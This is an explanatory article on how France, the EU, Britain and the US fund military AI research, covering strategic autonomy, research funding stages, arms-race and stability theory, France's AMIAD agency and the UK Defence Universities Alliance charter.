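# Military AI and strategic autonomy: how states fund defence AI research and the risks of a technology race

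## What strategic autonomy, defence research funding and an arms race are

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop, buy or use. It ranges from software that schedules spare parts or sorts satellite images to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Defence ministries in France, Britain, the United States and China fund research on military AI, some of it in universities. They want to gain an advantage over rivals and to depend less on foreign suppliers. European governments call the second aim strategic autonomy. Critics say these programmes contribute to an arms race and make war more likely.

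### Strategic autonomy

Strategic autonomy is a state's ability to make and carry out defence decisions without depending on technology or permission from others. The phrase comes from French military planning. According to *Autonomie stratégique* (2019), the French defence white paper of 1994, written after the Soviet collapse, used it to mean independence and freedom of political action. That independence required both nuclear weapons and forces able to act outside France's borders. The drafters expected that within a decade nuclear deterrence alone would no longer be enough to secure it.

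The European Union adopted the phrase in late 2013, in a narrower setting, when its heads of government declared that Europe needed a more integrated and competitive defence industry, which could also strengthen its strategic autonomy. *Strategic Autonomy*, a legal analysis of the term, compares this to the "small steps" of the EU's founders, who emphasised technical cooperation and kept the larger political stakes in the background. By November 2016 the member states' ministers had a working definition of the term as the capacity to act "autonomously when and where necessary and with partners wherever possible". From 2020 EU leaders also applied the term to the economy, and it spread to medical supplies, raw materials and data.

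EU governments agreed on the wording but still disagreed on the policy. In *Why European strategic autonomy matters*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, wrote that some governments saw autonomy as a way to regain some political independence from the United States. Most feared that talking about it would hasten an American withdrawal from Europe. He added that a state's degree of autonomy can vary with the issue and the other power involved.

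That observation fits AI well, because a state may control only some of what a military AI system needs. The system depends on models, data, computing power, the chips that provide it, and people who understand all of these. *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes this kind of partial control. The French armed forces ministry runs language models for its staff on its own secure network and favours those of the French company Mistral AI over those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its defence supercomputer, ASGARD, has operated under full French control since September 2025, but an American company, Hewlett-Packard, designed it, and it runs on chips from another, Nvidia. France can decide how to use the computer, but for now it would probably need American suppliers to replace it. RSIS expects France to achieve autonomy in operations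 but thinks full technological independence is unlikely.

Universities supply people more directly than they supply the other ingredients. When the French minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a defence AI agency at École Polytechnique, an engineering school under his ministry's authority, he told the school that its engineers and PhDs could help make France one of three indispensable nations in the technology (Lecornu, 2024, *Ordre du jour*).

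### From basic research to purchase

Research goes through a series of stages before it reaches an army, and the stages matter for any argument about what a university is doing when it takes defence money. The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, numbers each stage. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) reproduces the official definitions. The table below condenses them and adds an invented example, a drone that recognises vehicles.

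| Stage | What the money pays for | The drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | Study of fundamentals with no specific product in mind | Why image-recognition models fail on scenes unlike their training data |
| Applied research (6.2) | Possible solutions to a recognised military need, short of developing a system | Whether a model can find camouflaged vehicles in poor light |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | Components and subsystems, with tests in the field or in simulation | A camera and a model on an experimental drone |
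| Component development and prototypes (6.4) | Prototypes in realistic operating conditions | Flights against radio jamming |
| System development and demonstration (6.5) | Engineering before full production, including live-fire tests | The production design and its trials |
| Operational system development (6.7) | Upgrades to systems in service or approved for production | New software for drones that units already fly |

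Code 6.6 covers management and test ranges. The Pentagon normally buys a system after these research and development stages, using a separate procurement budget. Software fits this sequence badly because its makers keep changing it after delivery. In its 2021 budget request, the Pentagon added code 6.8 for pilot programmes that can use the same money to develop, test, buy and modify software.

Basic research is defined as work that has no particular application in view but lies in fields "related to long-term national security needs". A mathematician on a 6.1 grant may never see a weapon, but the ministry still has a military reason to fund the work.

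Most of the money goes to the later stages. Of the $143.7 billion that Congress provided for defence research and development in fiscal 2025, the first three stages received $18.9 billion, or 13%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on research spending. Upgrades to existing systems alone took $51.8 billion. Defence companies do most of the late-stage work. *Defense Science and Technology Funding* (Sargent, 2018) found that universities performed 48.8% of the Pentagon's basic research, the earliest stage, in fiscal 2016, compared with 22.9% for government laboratories and 18.2% for industry.

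A sum that is minor in a defence budget can be a large share of an academic field's federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) put the Pentagon's share of federal research money for university computer and information science at 46%.

### How a ministry pays

Funding instruments differ mainly in how much control the ministry keeps. With a research grant, academics propose projects, the ministry chooses among them, and the results usually appear in journals. Doctoral funding supports a student for several years. The ministry receives a thesis and, perhaps more usefully, gets to know someone it may later want to hire.

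In joint laboratories, ministry staff and academics work on the same problems, often for longer than a single grant. The American basic research budget has separate lines for university projects, for work that military laboratories choose themselves, and for centres involving both universities and industry. France's Ministère des Armées has committed €15 million to build a defence institute on the Polytechnique campus.

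A ministry can also employ researchers directly. France does so through AMIAD, its defence AI agency, which Lecornu likened to the atomic energy commission of 1945. Contracts suit work where the ministry knows what it wants delivered, and they can restrict who sees the results. Looser agreements, such as the memorandum AMIAD signed with Mistral AI, sometimes precede contracts. Britain chose a charter, which sets out what universities and the ministry expect of each other and need not involve any funding.

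### Why pay universities when companies build the best models?

Defence ministries know that the strongest AI comes from companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the Pentagon's research chief lists AI among the technologies whose development outside the defence sector has raised fears for America's military advantage. Jean-Michel Jacques, who chairs the defence committee of France's Assemblée nationale, said that civilian innovations feed military ones in France too. Ministries therefore buy from companies, but they also have several reasons to fund universities.

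One clear purpose of defence research funding is to attract and keep talent. The Ministère des Armées gives "raising awareness among young talents" as one purpose of its AI centre at Polytechnique. Sargent summarises a related argument from American supporters of defence science, who say that professors and good students stay in fields the military needs when funding is steady but leave when it is erratic. These supporters have an interest in the funding, though the mechanism is plausible.

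Some military problems also have no civilian market. French planners concluded from the war in Ukraine that their systems must keep working while an enemy jams their radio links and feeds them false images. A company selling to the general public has little reason to spend years on this problem.

A ministry may not want to give classified data to an outside company, especially a foreign one. Because universities publish their results and recruit from abroad, this concern is a better reason to hire their graduates into a government laboratory than to place the work on campus.

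Strategic autonomy also involves independence from suppliers. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) reports that governments increasingly see reliance on others for AI as a vulnerability, and that the growing ties between AI companies and militaries add to the worry. A government can also fall out with a domestic supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, although Bego mentions that dispute as a warning to companies. University research can give a ministry people able to judge, adapt and test what it buys, but not a substitute for a leading commercial model.

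### Dual-use technology, races and the security dilemma

A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military purposes. Bego places dual-use technologies on a spectrum. Commercial cloud services and language models sit near the civilian end, although armed forces now build them into systems for intelligence analysis and targeting. Software that guides a drone to its target sits near the military end, but it might also help an oil company monitor remote installations. This overlap makes military AI hard to count, because you can't tell from the title of an image-recognition project whether to include it.

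An arms race is a rapid, competitive build-up of military power in which rivals respond to each other. A standard example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses a stricter definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. His 1979 definition requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, as the historical norm. In an arms race, by his definition, growth exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. A state that modernises its forces with a particular enemy in mind therefore doesn't meet the definition on that basis alone. Other scholars use different thresholds, or none.

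A technology race is a competition to be first with a technology, whether or not it is a weapon. The American and Soviet race to the Moon was one, driven largely by prestige. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The review found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole because AI has many uses outside war. They accept that a technology race could include an arms race in military applications, but whether it does today is disputed.

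The security dilemma, as Robert Jervis described it in 1978, is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. It can arise at any level of spending. Before and during the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas helped to push Germany towards chemical weapons of its own. Both armies suffered from gas, and neither gained much by it. Charles Glaser, another theorist of the subject, adds that making a rival less secure may deter an attack, and does harm only if the rival responds in a way that leaves both sides no safer than before, or worse off. He also holds that arming can be the rational choice even when the rival is certain to respond.

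### Stability in a crisis and stability of the arms competition

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms against each other. Officials often use the term more loosely to mean peace between nuclear powers or even good relations in general. Acton (2013) argues in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that this loose usage leads people debating nuclear policy to misunderstand each other.

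Crisis stability concerns the hours or days in which leaders think war may be close. Thomas Schelling warned in 1960 that if a first strike could destroy much of the other side's nuclear force, each government would have a reason to fire before it lost the chance, and each would know that the other was thinking the same. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister, Lin Biao, feared an imminent nuclear attack and put the country's nuclear forces on alert.

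Arms race stability concerns the months and years outside a crisis, when a government that fears its weapons could be destroyed has time to build or deploy more. In early 1962, for example, Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike. This news seems to have contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba.

Acton regards these as one phenomenon on two timescales, since the same fear drives both. They are still worth separating, because one can increase while the other decreases. A state that builds missile submarines adds to the arms competition, but because submarines are hard to find, it has less reason to fire early in a crisis.

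Non-nuclear technology can affect both. Acton includes any conventional capability that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or its ability to operate them, and military AI could fit that description. Acton largely agrees with some critics that wars have political causes and that the design of weapons rarely decides them. He claims only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is much better if no side feels pressure to shoot first.

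### The two charges, and the ministries' answer

Critics argue that military AI programmes feed a race and erode strategic stability. Arbel and Tokson (2026) make both arguments in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They say that each country's investment looks like aggressive intent to the other, which then invests more. They also say that a state which believed its rival was close to a decisive weapon might prefer to attack at once, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The Kroc Institute, a centre for peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, also objects to the expense.

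The charge that states are in a race and the charge that stability suffers need different evidence. The first requires evidence that rivals are spending or building in response to each other. The second could be true without a race, if a single unreliable warning system misled a government in a crisis. A race might also leave crises no more dangerous than before, as the submarine example suggests.

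Defence ministries answer that falling behind is the greater danger. The Department of War (2026) wrote of "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" in its January AI strategy. Its head, Pete Hegseth, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. Lecornu's aim was less ambitious but equally urgent. He said the French army would either stake its claim in AI or fall behind, according to a line quoted at an Assemblée nationale hearing in January 2025.

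The answer has some force, because a state that holds back alone may become weaker. But it is just as persuasive in Beijing as in Washington or Paris, and if every ministry acts on it, each one's spending gives the others a reason to spend.

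## France and the European Union: paying for AI that does not depend on foreign suppliers

France responded to this pressure by creating its own developer of military AI and basing its researchers on the campus of an engineering school. The European Union, which has no army to equip, pays companies and universities from several countries to do defence research together and attaches conditions to the money.

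### How AMIAD began, and what it has to spend

Work on AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, started before Lecornu's speech at École Polytechnique in March 2024. The ministry had issued an instruction on its AI strategy in January and hired Bertrand Rondepierre from Google DeepMind as director, starting on 1 February. The government signed the founding decree in April, and the agency opened on 1 May. It answers to the minister under the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence* (2024). A separate procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), runs most French weapons programmes.

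Lecornu promised a budget of €300 million a year, 300 French engineers and researchers, and a supercomputer for secret data by 2025 (École Polytechnique, 2024).

The agency's budget is the hardest to trace. Research Professional News pointed out at the time that €300 million a year would use up all of the €2 billion the government had promised for defence AI between 2024 and 2030. Rondepierre told MPs in January 2025 that the ministry had chosen not to transfer all the AI funds to his agency, and that the DGA kept many programmes, including a combat drone (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). The ministry's 2025 budget did contain €300 million for AI, €100 million more than before, but that sum was for defence AI in general, according to a ministry release reprinted by AASSDN (2024), an association of French intelligence veterans.

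An Assemblée nationale report on the 2026 budget puts total spending on AI and data at nearly €2 billion over the seven years. This includes €600 million that the ministry added in 2024 to buy computers, run AMIAD and pay for some new applications, or about €86 million a year if spread evenly. Unless AMIAD has other large sources of income, its own budget is probably well below €300 million.

How to divide the total remains a political question. In April 2026 MPs rejected an amendment that would have reserved €500 million of it for AI that helps commanders make decisions. According to the amendment's text, published by the Assemblée nationale, command software might otherwise lose out to uses that industry finds easier to deliver.

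AMIAD has recruited more slowly than its target of 300 staff suggests, though not obviously slowly for a new public body. It had 105 staff at the start of 2025, about half of them from existing ministry teams. In March 2026 the ministry was still aiming for 300 by the end of the year, according to AASSDN's *Innovation* (2026), another reprint of ministry material. Rondepierre said he can't match private salaries but can pay enough that money rarely stops someone from joining. He can also offer unusual work, and some of his experts have gone to sea on the frigate *Forbin*. He expects many recruits to leave eventually for large technology companies, and he planned the agency with that in mind. About a tenth of the staff are meant to be military personnel on postings of two or three years, who would then take what they have learned back to their units.

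The ASGARD supercomputer arrived roughly on schedule at Mont-Valérien, a fort just outside Paris. By June 2026 it was training models on classified data, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026).

### Doctorates, laboratories and who sets the questions

AMIAD's research centre strengthened École Polytechnique's long-standing ties with the military, so it is weak evidence of what a civilian university would accept. The school's French engineering students have military status and wear uniform. Lecornu told them that this gave them "a lifelong responsibility to the country", and recalled that he had proposed €1 billion for the school over seven years. The school had already set up a centre for defence and security research in 2021, and in the 2023–24 academic year it brought back a compulsory defence course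 for all its engineers.

The centre also works with researchers from other institutions. In July 2024, AMIAD presented its first four doctoral projects, supervised by academics, at a French AI conference in La Rochelle (AMIAD, 2024). The third column below describes each subject in plain language.

| Thesis | Supervisors | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a captioner for synthetic data annotation | V. Kalogeiton (École Polytechnique) and D. Picard (ENPC, a civil engineering school) | Software that describes artificial images, so that other models can learn from them |
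| Detection of coordinated influence campaigns | O. Goga (CNRS, the national research organisation) | Finding groups of accounts that work together to sway opinion |
| Multi-modal, efficient and robust reinforcement learning for exploration | D. Filliat (ENSTA Paris, an engineering school) | Machines that learn by trial and error to explore, using several kinds of input |
| *Murmures des images* ("Whispers of images") | P. Musé and R. Grompone (Centre Borelli, a mathematics laboratory) | Using the noise patterns in a picture to tell whether someone has faked it |

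All four projects could have come from a civilian laboratory, and none is a weapons project. Newspapers and election authorities could use better ways to find fake images and influence campaigns, but AMIAD also has military uses for the same methods. Rondepierre told MPs that the agency already supplies the French cyber command with tools to detect such campaigns, and that it also builds systems to design a response and "obtain an operational effect". He gave no details in public. A doctoral student's work on detection may help defend public debate, and may also contribute to software that France uses to influence public debate elsewhere.

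The agency chooses the broad fields. Its 2024 slides list language models, trustworthy AI, robotics, disinformation and "frugal" AI, which needs little data or computing power. According to the slides, the centre should also anticipate scientific obstacles likely to affect the ministry's systems and start research on them. Academics supervise the theses, but the slides don't show who proposed each subject. The subjects are probably negotiated within limits that the ministry sets. Supervisors have plenty of freedom over method and some over the question, but less chance of funding for a question outside the listed fields.

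The ministry also has reasons to leave the work open. One declared aim of the centre is to earn credibility by publishing at the best international level, which it can't do with secret results. Another is to bring in young people who could later move to AMIAD's technical site at Bruz, in Brittany, or to the armed forces, so a student's thesis subject may matter less than whether the student stays in defence work.

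In February 2026 AMIAD signed an agreement with ENSTA, one of the schools on AMIAD's first thesis list, for a joint laboratory called LARIAD that will work on AI in robots and drones. According to Theatrum Belli's *Ministère des Armées* (2026), the laboratory is meant to develop both partners' research programmes and share technology and resources between their teams. It is harder for an academic to leave a laboratory that shares its staff and equipment with the ministry than to decline to supervise another thesis.

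Academics can also get defence money without going through AMIAD. The ministry's innovation agency and the national research agency run Astrid, a programme to explore technologies of interest to defence. Its budget for 2026 is €15 million, up from €10 million, and covers far more than AI.

### Mistral, Dassault and a unit of robots

Rondepierre said AMIAD could make a product itself, pay someone to make it, or make it with a partner. He said he had no reason to use his own staff where a company could deliver at the right level, price and time. For language models, that company is Mistral AI. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), the memorandum that AMIAD and Mistral signed in March 2025 covers joint research on robotics, automation, models that handle several kinds of data, and models small enough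 to run on board a vehicle or weapon. It also covers turning some of Mistral's technology into finished products for the French forces.

A framework agreement followed in January 2026. Marchandon reported for Reuters, in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, that it lets the ministry's forces, directorates and services use Mistral's models, software and services. It also covers several public bodies, including the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service. Mistral will fine-tune its models on defence data, which means training them further for particular jobs. The atomic energy commission designs France's nuclear warheads, but its inclusion doesn't mean that Mistral's models will be used in that work. Rondepierre has repeatedly cited nuclear deterrence as the clearest case where the state must be able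 to build its own AI.

The publicly known tasks include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and working on the Pendragon robot unit (Thierry, 2026, *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*). The ministry's general assistant, GenIAI, had more than 100,000 users by April 2026, according to RSIS.

Rondepierre thinks the arrangement suits both sides. The ministry gets expertise it lacks, and Mistral gets a demanding customer with problems few of its other clients share, such as analysing satellite images that record many more wavelengths than the eye can see. He also said he doesn't want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because that would pull it away from the business that made it good. This is sensible, but it makes France's supply of military language models depend on Mistral staying competitive in a civilian market the ministry doesn't control.

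AMIAD has to work with an established manufacturer on aircraft. At the Paris Air Show in June 2025, it signed a memorandum with Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale fighter, to begin research on several uses of AI in air combat. *Collaboration between AMIAD and Dassault Aviation*, the company's announcement as carried by ASDNews, specifies that the AI will be under human supervision and describes the project as a test of joint development. A few months earlier, Rondepierre had outlined a method in which a program would learn to fly and fight in a simulator, by playing against the machine, before it controlled a real aircraft. He gave MPs no date for the flight.

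Pendragon is the most ambitious project that AMIAD runs itself. It is meant to give the French army its first autonomous robotic unit in 2027, eventually with 75 drones and ground robots that coordinate to reach a military objective. The 2026 budget allows the ministry to sign contracts worth €45 million for the project and to pay out €35 million that year. When Catherine Vautrin, Lecornu's successor as minister, visited Bruz in June 2026, the visit programme included a demonstration of automated identification and firing.

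It is unclear how much a human would decide in such an "autonomous unit". Rondepierre told MPs that a commander can either approve each shot or, where jamming will cut the radio link, set the conditions for firing beforehand and let the drone act on them alone. He insisted that the commander remains responsible in both cases, but a drone used in the second way is an autonomous weapon.

France has also changed how it buys defence AI. In June 2026 Vautrin declared defence AI an "essential security interest", a status that lets a government depart from the EU's normal purchasing rules. The ministry said this could cut some delays from months to weeks and make it easier to bring in start-ups (Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported that by November the DGA was reviewing its contract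 clauses to make arms companies accept AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. The review addresses a problem Rondepierre had raised, which is that the navy can put a small company's algorithm in a submarine only if the submarine's builder leaves room for it.

### What France controls and what it still buys

Rondepierre sets a fairly modest standard for sovereignty. In *Bertrand Rondepierre*, an undated Ministère des Armées interview, he called it unrealistic to want to produce everything at home. He said France should first master existing technology, so that it could do the work itself if it lost access to some of it. One can check whether France meets this standard for each part of the system.

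France depends least on foreign suppliers for hosting. The ministry can run Mistral's models on French infrastructure and train others on ASGARD without sending secret files abroad. It also owns its data, although it can't always use them. Rondepierre complained in early 2025 that the secrecy rules are still designed for paper documents in a safe, and that intelligence, tactical and logistics data are kept in separate systems with different classifications. He called this his main problem for the year.

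In October 2026 the ministry was promoting Arcadia, a digital system for handling millions of pieces of data a minute, as an alternative to the American giants. The chief of the defence staff said in Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) that France can't leave control of data to either China or the United States. In the French trade press, Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* (2026) treats reliance on American technology as a central issue for the forces' freedom of action.

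The ministry's control over models depends more on outside developers. It can run, adapt and inspect models, and AMIAD audits outside products for security before using them. Rondepierre said in January 2025 that retraining a large language model for defence in a reasonable time would take the whole of the computer then available. He also wants staff who could carry on if developers stopped releasing models for anyone to download. AMIAD could probably keep an existing model useful for a while, but leading models improve quickly, and it would struggle to produce one without Mistral.

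Chips are the weakest point in France's effort to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The ministry said in June 2026 that it must "control the dependencies to which it consents", but Rondepierre told MPs that Nvidia has a near-monopoly and that France is obliged to buy from it. He added that software and hardware are so closely tied that the ministry would have to think hard about how to use a European chip even if one became available. Computers like ASGARD become obsolete within a few years, so France faces the same dependence each time it replaces one.

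French officials apply similar reasoning to drones. According to the parliamentary report on the 2026 budget, the army will have to accept buying some small drones from civilian manufacturers, but sovereignty depends less on the aircraft than on the sensors and other equipment that France adds. This reasoning holds for a cheap airframe with many possible suppliers, but it is much weaker for AI chips, where France has one main supplier and no comparable substitute.

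France's smaller budget also limits the policy. MPs from several parties asked how the country could keep up with American and Chinese spending. Rondepierre replied that his means were enough for his present tasks and that France doesn't operate on the same order of magnitude. That is convincing for translation software or a better gunsight, which don't require an American budget, but less so for the ambition to lead Europe and be among the top three military AI powers.

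### The European Defence Fund

Countries could in principle afford more together, and the European Defence Fund is the EU's attempt at this. The EU treaties bar the common budget from paying for military operations, so Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which created the fund, relies on the treaty articles on industry and research. The EU can therefore help develop a weapon as industrial policy, while each government decides whether to buy and use it.

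The regulation gave the fund €7.95 billion for 2021 to 2027, with about a third for research and two thirds for development. One French MP called the European effort modest when he questioned Rondepierre. That description fits the fund's budget, which averages about €1.1 billion a year across all fields of defence technology. France alone has budgeted about the same amount for its early-stage defence studies in 2026.

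Some of the conditions are meant to protect autonomy. A project normally needs at least three organisations from three different countries. They must be based and managed in the EU or an associated country such as Norway. A company controlled from outside these countries can join only with security guarantees approved by its host government. The results must also stay free of restrictions by outside governments, because American export rules can give Washington a say over where a European weapon with American parts may go.

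One of the fund's first calls, in 2021, was for work on "frugal learning", methods that let an AI system adapt quickly from little data. AMIAD also lists this theme, because an army rarely has thousands of labelled pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle. Universities can join the consortia, and the terms suit them best for research projects, where the fund can cover all eligible costs. For prototypes, the fund's share starts at 20%, with bonuses available, and governments or companies are expected to pay the rest.

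Joint development can be slow. The Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone that France is developing with Germany, Italy and Spain, will not enter service until after 2032, and the French minister has spoken of possibly leaving the programme. A similar delay would do more harm in AI, where a model can be out of date within a year. The national and European efforts also seem to have run rather separately. In January 2025 Rondepierre told MPs that no one was consulting him on European defence, though he expected military AI to need a European dimension, at least in industry.

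Unlike French national spending, the fund has a published rule against paying for certain autonomous weapons. Article 10 of the regulation excludes the development of lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow for "meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions when carrying out strikes against humans". It makes an exception for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

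The rule applies to strikes against people, so a system that attacks only unoccupied vehicles or other drones falls outside it. It requires that meaningful human control be possible, so a weapon could comply by having a mode for such control that its users later switch off. The regulation doesn't define "meaningful", and Rondepierre's jammed drone is a hard case. A commander who sets precise conditions for a single flight over a known battlefield has arguably made the decision to strike. That becomes hard to argue when the conditions are vaguer, the flight is longer and civilians are nearby.

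The rule in Article 10 also applies only to the fund's money, so France can still pay for Pendragon from its own budget. One MP complained to Rondepierre that the EU holds France back by forbidding autonomous drones. Rondepierre answered, subject to checking, that defence is exempt from such EU law and remains a matter for national governments. Article 10 may still have some influence, since companies that want European money have a reason to design human control into their systems early.

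### Opening civilian research money to dual-use work

The EU spends far more on civilian research than on the defence fund. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, runs until the end of 2027, and the regulation behind it requires an "exclusive focus on civil applications". Scientists may work on dual-use technology, but the project's aim can't be military.

In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper with three options: improve the links between the existing civilian and defence programmes, drop the exclusively civilian focus in parts of the next research programme, or create a separate fund for dual-use work. Supporters of change argue that the current separation makes Europe pay twice for similar research and keeps useful civilian results from reaching defence projects. The main worry is that military involvement would bring secrecy and export controls into a programme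 that depends on open publication and on partners from many countries.

The Commission has since moved towards opening its research funding to dual-use projects. In April 2025 it proposed an early exception for start-ups funded through the European Innovation Council. In July 2025 it proposed a €175 billion research programme for 2028 to 2034 that would be open to projects with dual-use potential. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text before it can take effect. If the change survives, a laboratory could cite the military value of its work as a reason to fund it, whereas today it has to limit its proposal to civilian uses. Universities that have committed themselves to civilian research, as some in Germany have, would then have to look more closely at grants they could previously assume were civilian.

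## Britain: a charter between universities and the defence ministry

Britain's defence ministry has asked universities to sign a public commitment. Members of its Defence Universities Alliance promise to expand their defence research, publicise it, and help the armed forces and arms companies recruit their students. The alliance covers defence technology in general, and its charter doesn't mention AI, though the launch announcement listed AI and robotics among the fields it should supply with graduates. In AI specifically, the government has also pursued strategic autonomy through a procurement scheme for British start-ups and an agreement to train models on Ukrainian battlefield images.

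### From a rumoured paper to 35 members

The idea seems to have begun as a response to China, though the evidence for this is one newspaper's account of an unpublished document. Shortly before the 2024 general election, the *Telegraph* reported on a secret policy paper for Labour's leaders, which proposed an alliance of defence-focused universities because China was "out-innovating" the West. Salmon, writing for the higher education site Wonkhe in *The Defence Universities Alliance opens for business*, says the newspaper compared the proposal to the Seven Sons of National Defence, the seven Chinese universities with the closest links to China's armed forces. Salmon sees international competition in the final scheme too, even if ministers don't say so publicly.

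In 2025 the government's Strategic Defence Review recommended "anchor partnerships" with a small set of trusted universities. That September, the government announced the Defence Universities Alliance in its Defence Industrial Strategy, promising to support defence careers and "encourage ethical defence and security research" (quoted in Pashby, 2026, *Activists call out Labour’s ‘dangerous militarisation of higher education’*). The Ministry of Defence opened applications on 20 April 2026 and planned to choose up to 20 founding members, according to its *Apply to become a founding member of the Defence Universities Alliance*. Almost 100 universities applied. The alliance had far more members than planned when the defence minister Luke Pollard launched it at the University of Manchester on 13 July.

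The Defence Universities Alliance launched with 35 universities, all named in the ministry's launch announcement, which is reprinted in the Henry Royce Institute's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK partner* (2026). The University of Manchester's public announcement (2026) also gives 35, but its staff pages and the University of Oxford's *Oxford joins new Defence Universities Alliance* give 34. The ministry's list is ordered by region except for its last entry, Cranfield, which comes after Belfast. Cranfield may have been added late, which would explain the lower figure.

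Of the 35 members, 29 are in England, three in Scotland, two in Wales and one in Northern Ireland. Oxford, Edinburgh and University College London (UCL) are members, but Cambridge and Imperial College London are not. The list doesn't show which other universities applied and failed and which didn't apply. The University of East Anglia confirmed in answer to a freedom of information request that it didn't apply (University of East Anglia's *FOI_26-186 Application to Defence Universities Alliance* (2026)).

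Under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Membership Application Guidance* (2026), applicants needed an existing defence connection and a basic standard of research security (or a credible plan to reach it within six months). They also had to declare that they would sign the charter and to have already signed the Armed Forces Covenant, a pledge to support serving and former military personnel. Officials then scored each application, giving equal weight to research, to skills and careers, and to "promotion and collaboration".

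The ministry also screened applicants' foreign partnerships, to check that their research wasn't strengthening an adversary's armed forces. Salmon suggests that China might become less willing to work with universities that are publicly part of Britain's defence establishment, and that British universities might grow more cautious too.

### What universities promise

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026) has 14 clauses on members' obligations. The table puts each one in plain words.

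| Clause | What a member promises |
|---|---|
| 1a | Actively grow research activity and capacity in fields relevant to defence, in support of defence aims |
| 1b | Meet a minimum standard of research security |
| 1c | Work towards being a model of research security for other universities, and follow government guidance on it |
| 1d | Uphold the national concordat on research integrity |
| 2a | Publicise its defence work and the importance of supporting defence and national security |
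| 2b | Promote defence careers as part of balanced, impartial careers guidance |
| 2c | Allow and support defence companies and the armed forces at careers events |
| 2d | Help to provide courses and skills that defence needs |
| 2e | Help to train people who already work in defence |
| 2f | Use the alliance's industry contacts to support students considering defence careers |
| 3a | Assist the wider defence community "where applicable" |
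| 3b | Give time and expertise to the alliance |
| 3c | Share expertise and run joint programmes with other members |
| 3d | Detect and resist foreign interference with its autonomy, free speech or academic freedom |

Clause 1a is the central promise, but it sets no target or date, so a university could probably satisfy it with a modest increase in defence research. A member that let its defence research shrink because its academics had become more interested in other subjects would still find it hard to argue that it was keeping the promise.

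Clause 2a includes two requests: that universities publish a list of their defence projects, and that they publicise the importance of supporting defence. The list would help critics as much as the ministry, since campaigners have long complained that such work is hard to trace. The second request is for advocacy. Many academics would agree with the message, but the charter commits the whole institution to it, including academics who disagree.

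Clause 3d protects against interference from abroad. If a British ministry pressed a member to change its research, the university would have to rely on its own rules and on the law. English law offers some help. In a letter to the Office for Students, England's universities regulator, the ministers for skills and defence acknowledged a statutory duty to protect universities' institutional autonomy (Smith and Pollard, 2026).

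In return, the ministry offers strategic direction on what defence needs and a chance to influence that direction. It also promises to build a network of defence-funded students and researchers, though the charter doesn't specify any amount of money. Other promises are to strengthen members' ties with industry, advise them on research security, and improve their access to ministers, senior civil servants and the ministry's chief scientific adviser.

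Two ministry officials chair the alliance, and the ministry provides its secretariat. Members have seats on a steering committee, as does Universities UK, the sector's representative body, which speaks for universities outside the alliance. Membership lasts for life, though a university can leave at any time without penalty. The ministry can also expel a member over national security concerns or "behaviours against the aims of the DUA" (Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). The document gives no examples, so it is unclear whether a university could be expelled for barring arms companies from its careers fairs.

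### The money outside the charter

Clause 1a goes beyond members' duties and states that the ministry is working with the science department and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of civilian research, "to ensure UKRI funding provides greater support to Defence aims and objectives".

This could matter more than any of the 14 clauses, because UKRI has much more to spend on research than the ministry. Its delivery plan gives it a budget of £9.2 billion for 2026–27, while Salmon puts the ministry's research and development budget at a little over £2 billion. The charter doesn't specify how much of UKRI's money, or which part of it, should support defence. UKRI has promised to protect the £3.7 billion it is spending this year on curiosity-driven research. Money for defence is more likely to come from the £1.9 billion it has for government priorities, which already include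 national security, clean energy and health, according to the London Mathematical Society's *UKRI Budget Allocation*.

In its policy statement *National security and defence research*, last updated in May 2026, the research funder UKRI supports each researcher's right to choose whether to do defence work and holds that universities shouldn't penalise either choice. The policy doesn't protect the amount of funding available for other research, so if more of the priority budget goes to defence, a computer scientist who is free to refuse military work could still find fewer grants for anything else.

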